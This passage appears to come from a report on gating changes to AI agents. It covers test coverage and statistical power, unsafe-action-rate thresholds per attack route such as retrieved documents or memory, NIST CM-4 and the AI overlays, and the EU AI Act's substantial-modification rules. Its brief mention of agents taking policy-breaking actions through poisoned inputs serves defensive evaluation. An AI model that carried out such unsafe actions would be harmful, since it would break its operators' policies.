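Bhardwaj's release gate deploys a change if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour. It blocks the change if any scenario fails, and sends it to a person if a result is inconclusive or the coverage is too low. Coverage includes the share of the agent's tools that the tests have used. After Change A, the assistant's old tests would use three of its four tools. Change B would leave this share at 100%, even if no test opened the payroll store. A list of the added access pairs and paths identifies this missing coverage, because a new test should try each one.

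Testing this way can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Even 100 runs per scenario may be too few. For an agent with a 90% pass rate, the formula in *AgentAssay* gives about 189 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop, although the figure stated in the text is 109. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. Those experiments also cost much less than the estimate, at $227 for 7,605 runs.

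Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the unsafe action rate as the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks its policy. As an example of a release gate, they propose blocking any change that raises this rate by more than 2 percentage points on any attack route, such as retrieved documents or memory.

However, a two-point rise is smaller than the random variation in a test of ordinary size. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give 100 trials per route as an example. If the true unsafe action rate is 10% both before and after a change, two sets of 100 trials will still show a rise of more than two points about 28% of the time. Their survey lists eight routes, and if the results for each are independent, a harmless change has about a 93% chance of failing on at least one. Reliably detecting a real rise from 10% to 12% would take roughly 3,800 trials per route for each configuration.

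The gate could keep the two-point limit by using Bhardwaj's three verdicts. It would block a change if the whole confidence interval for the increase were above two points, approve it if the whole interval were below, and otherwise send the change to a person. With a practical number of runs, most changes would go to a person, who could use the list of added access to decide how much the uncertainty matters.

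### Official duties to review changes

Some organisations must analyse changes even if they use none of these measures. Control CM-4 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal information systems, requires an organisation to analyse a change's potential effects on security and privacy before making it. Open Security Architecture's *CM-04 Impact Analyses*, a copy of the control, lists CM-4 in the baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and in the privacy baseline. Under the guidance, reviewers with the necessary skills study the system's design documents and how the change affects existing controls. A list of the access pairs and paths that the change adds would give them a good starting point.

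NIST has been adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adjusted for a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents and systems of several agents among the proposed uses. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline for discussion, but it covered predictive AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records that the project took this new name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The renaming didn't alter documents NIST had already issued. For a change to an agent, the general wording of CM-4 remains the starting point.

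Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system goes on the market or into service, that the provider's original conformity assessment didn't foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

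These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An assistant that helps staff answer support tickets would normally fall outside them, so Change B wouldn't require a new assessment, however many stores it opened. If the company started using the assistant to screen job applicants, its new purpose could make it high-risk, even with no new tools.

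The Act sets no limit on added access. If a provider plans for an agent to gain forty document stores and includes this in the original assessment, adding them later isn't a substantial modification. Adding a single unplanned tool could be a substantial modification if it undermined the system's compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. An assessor can use the measured difference to decide what to examine, but still has to compare it with the original plan and the legal requirements.
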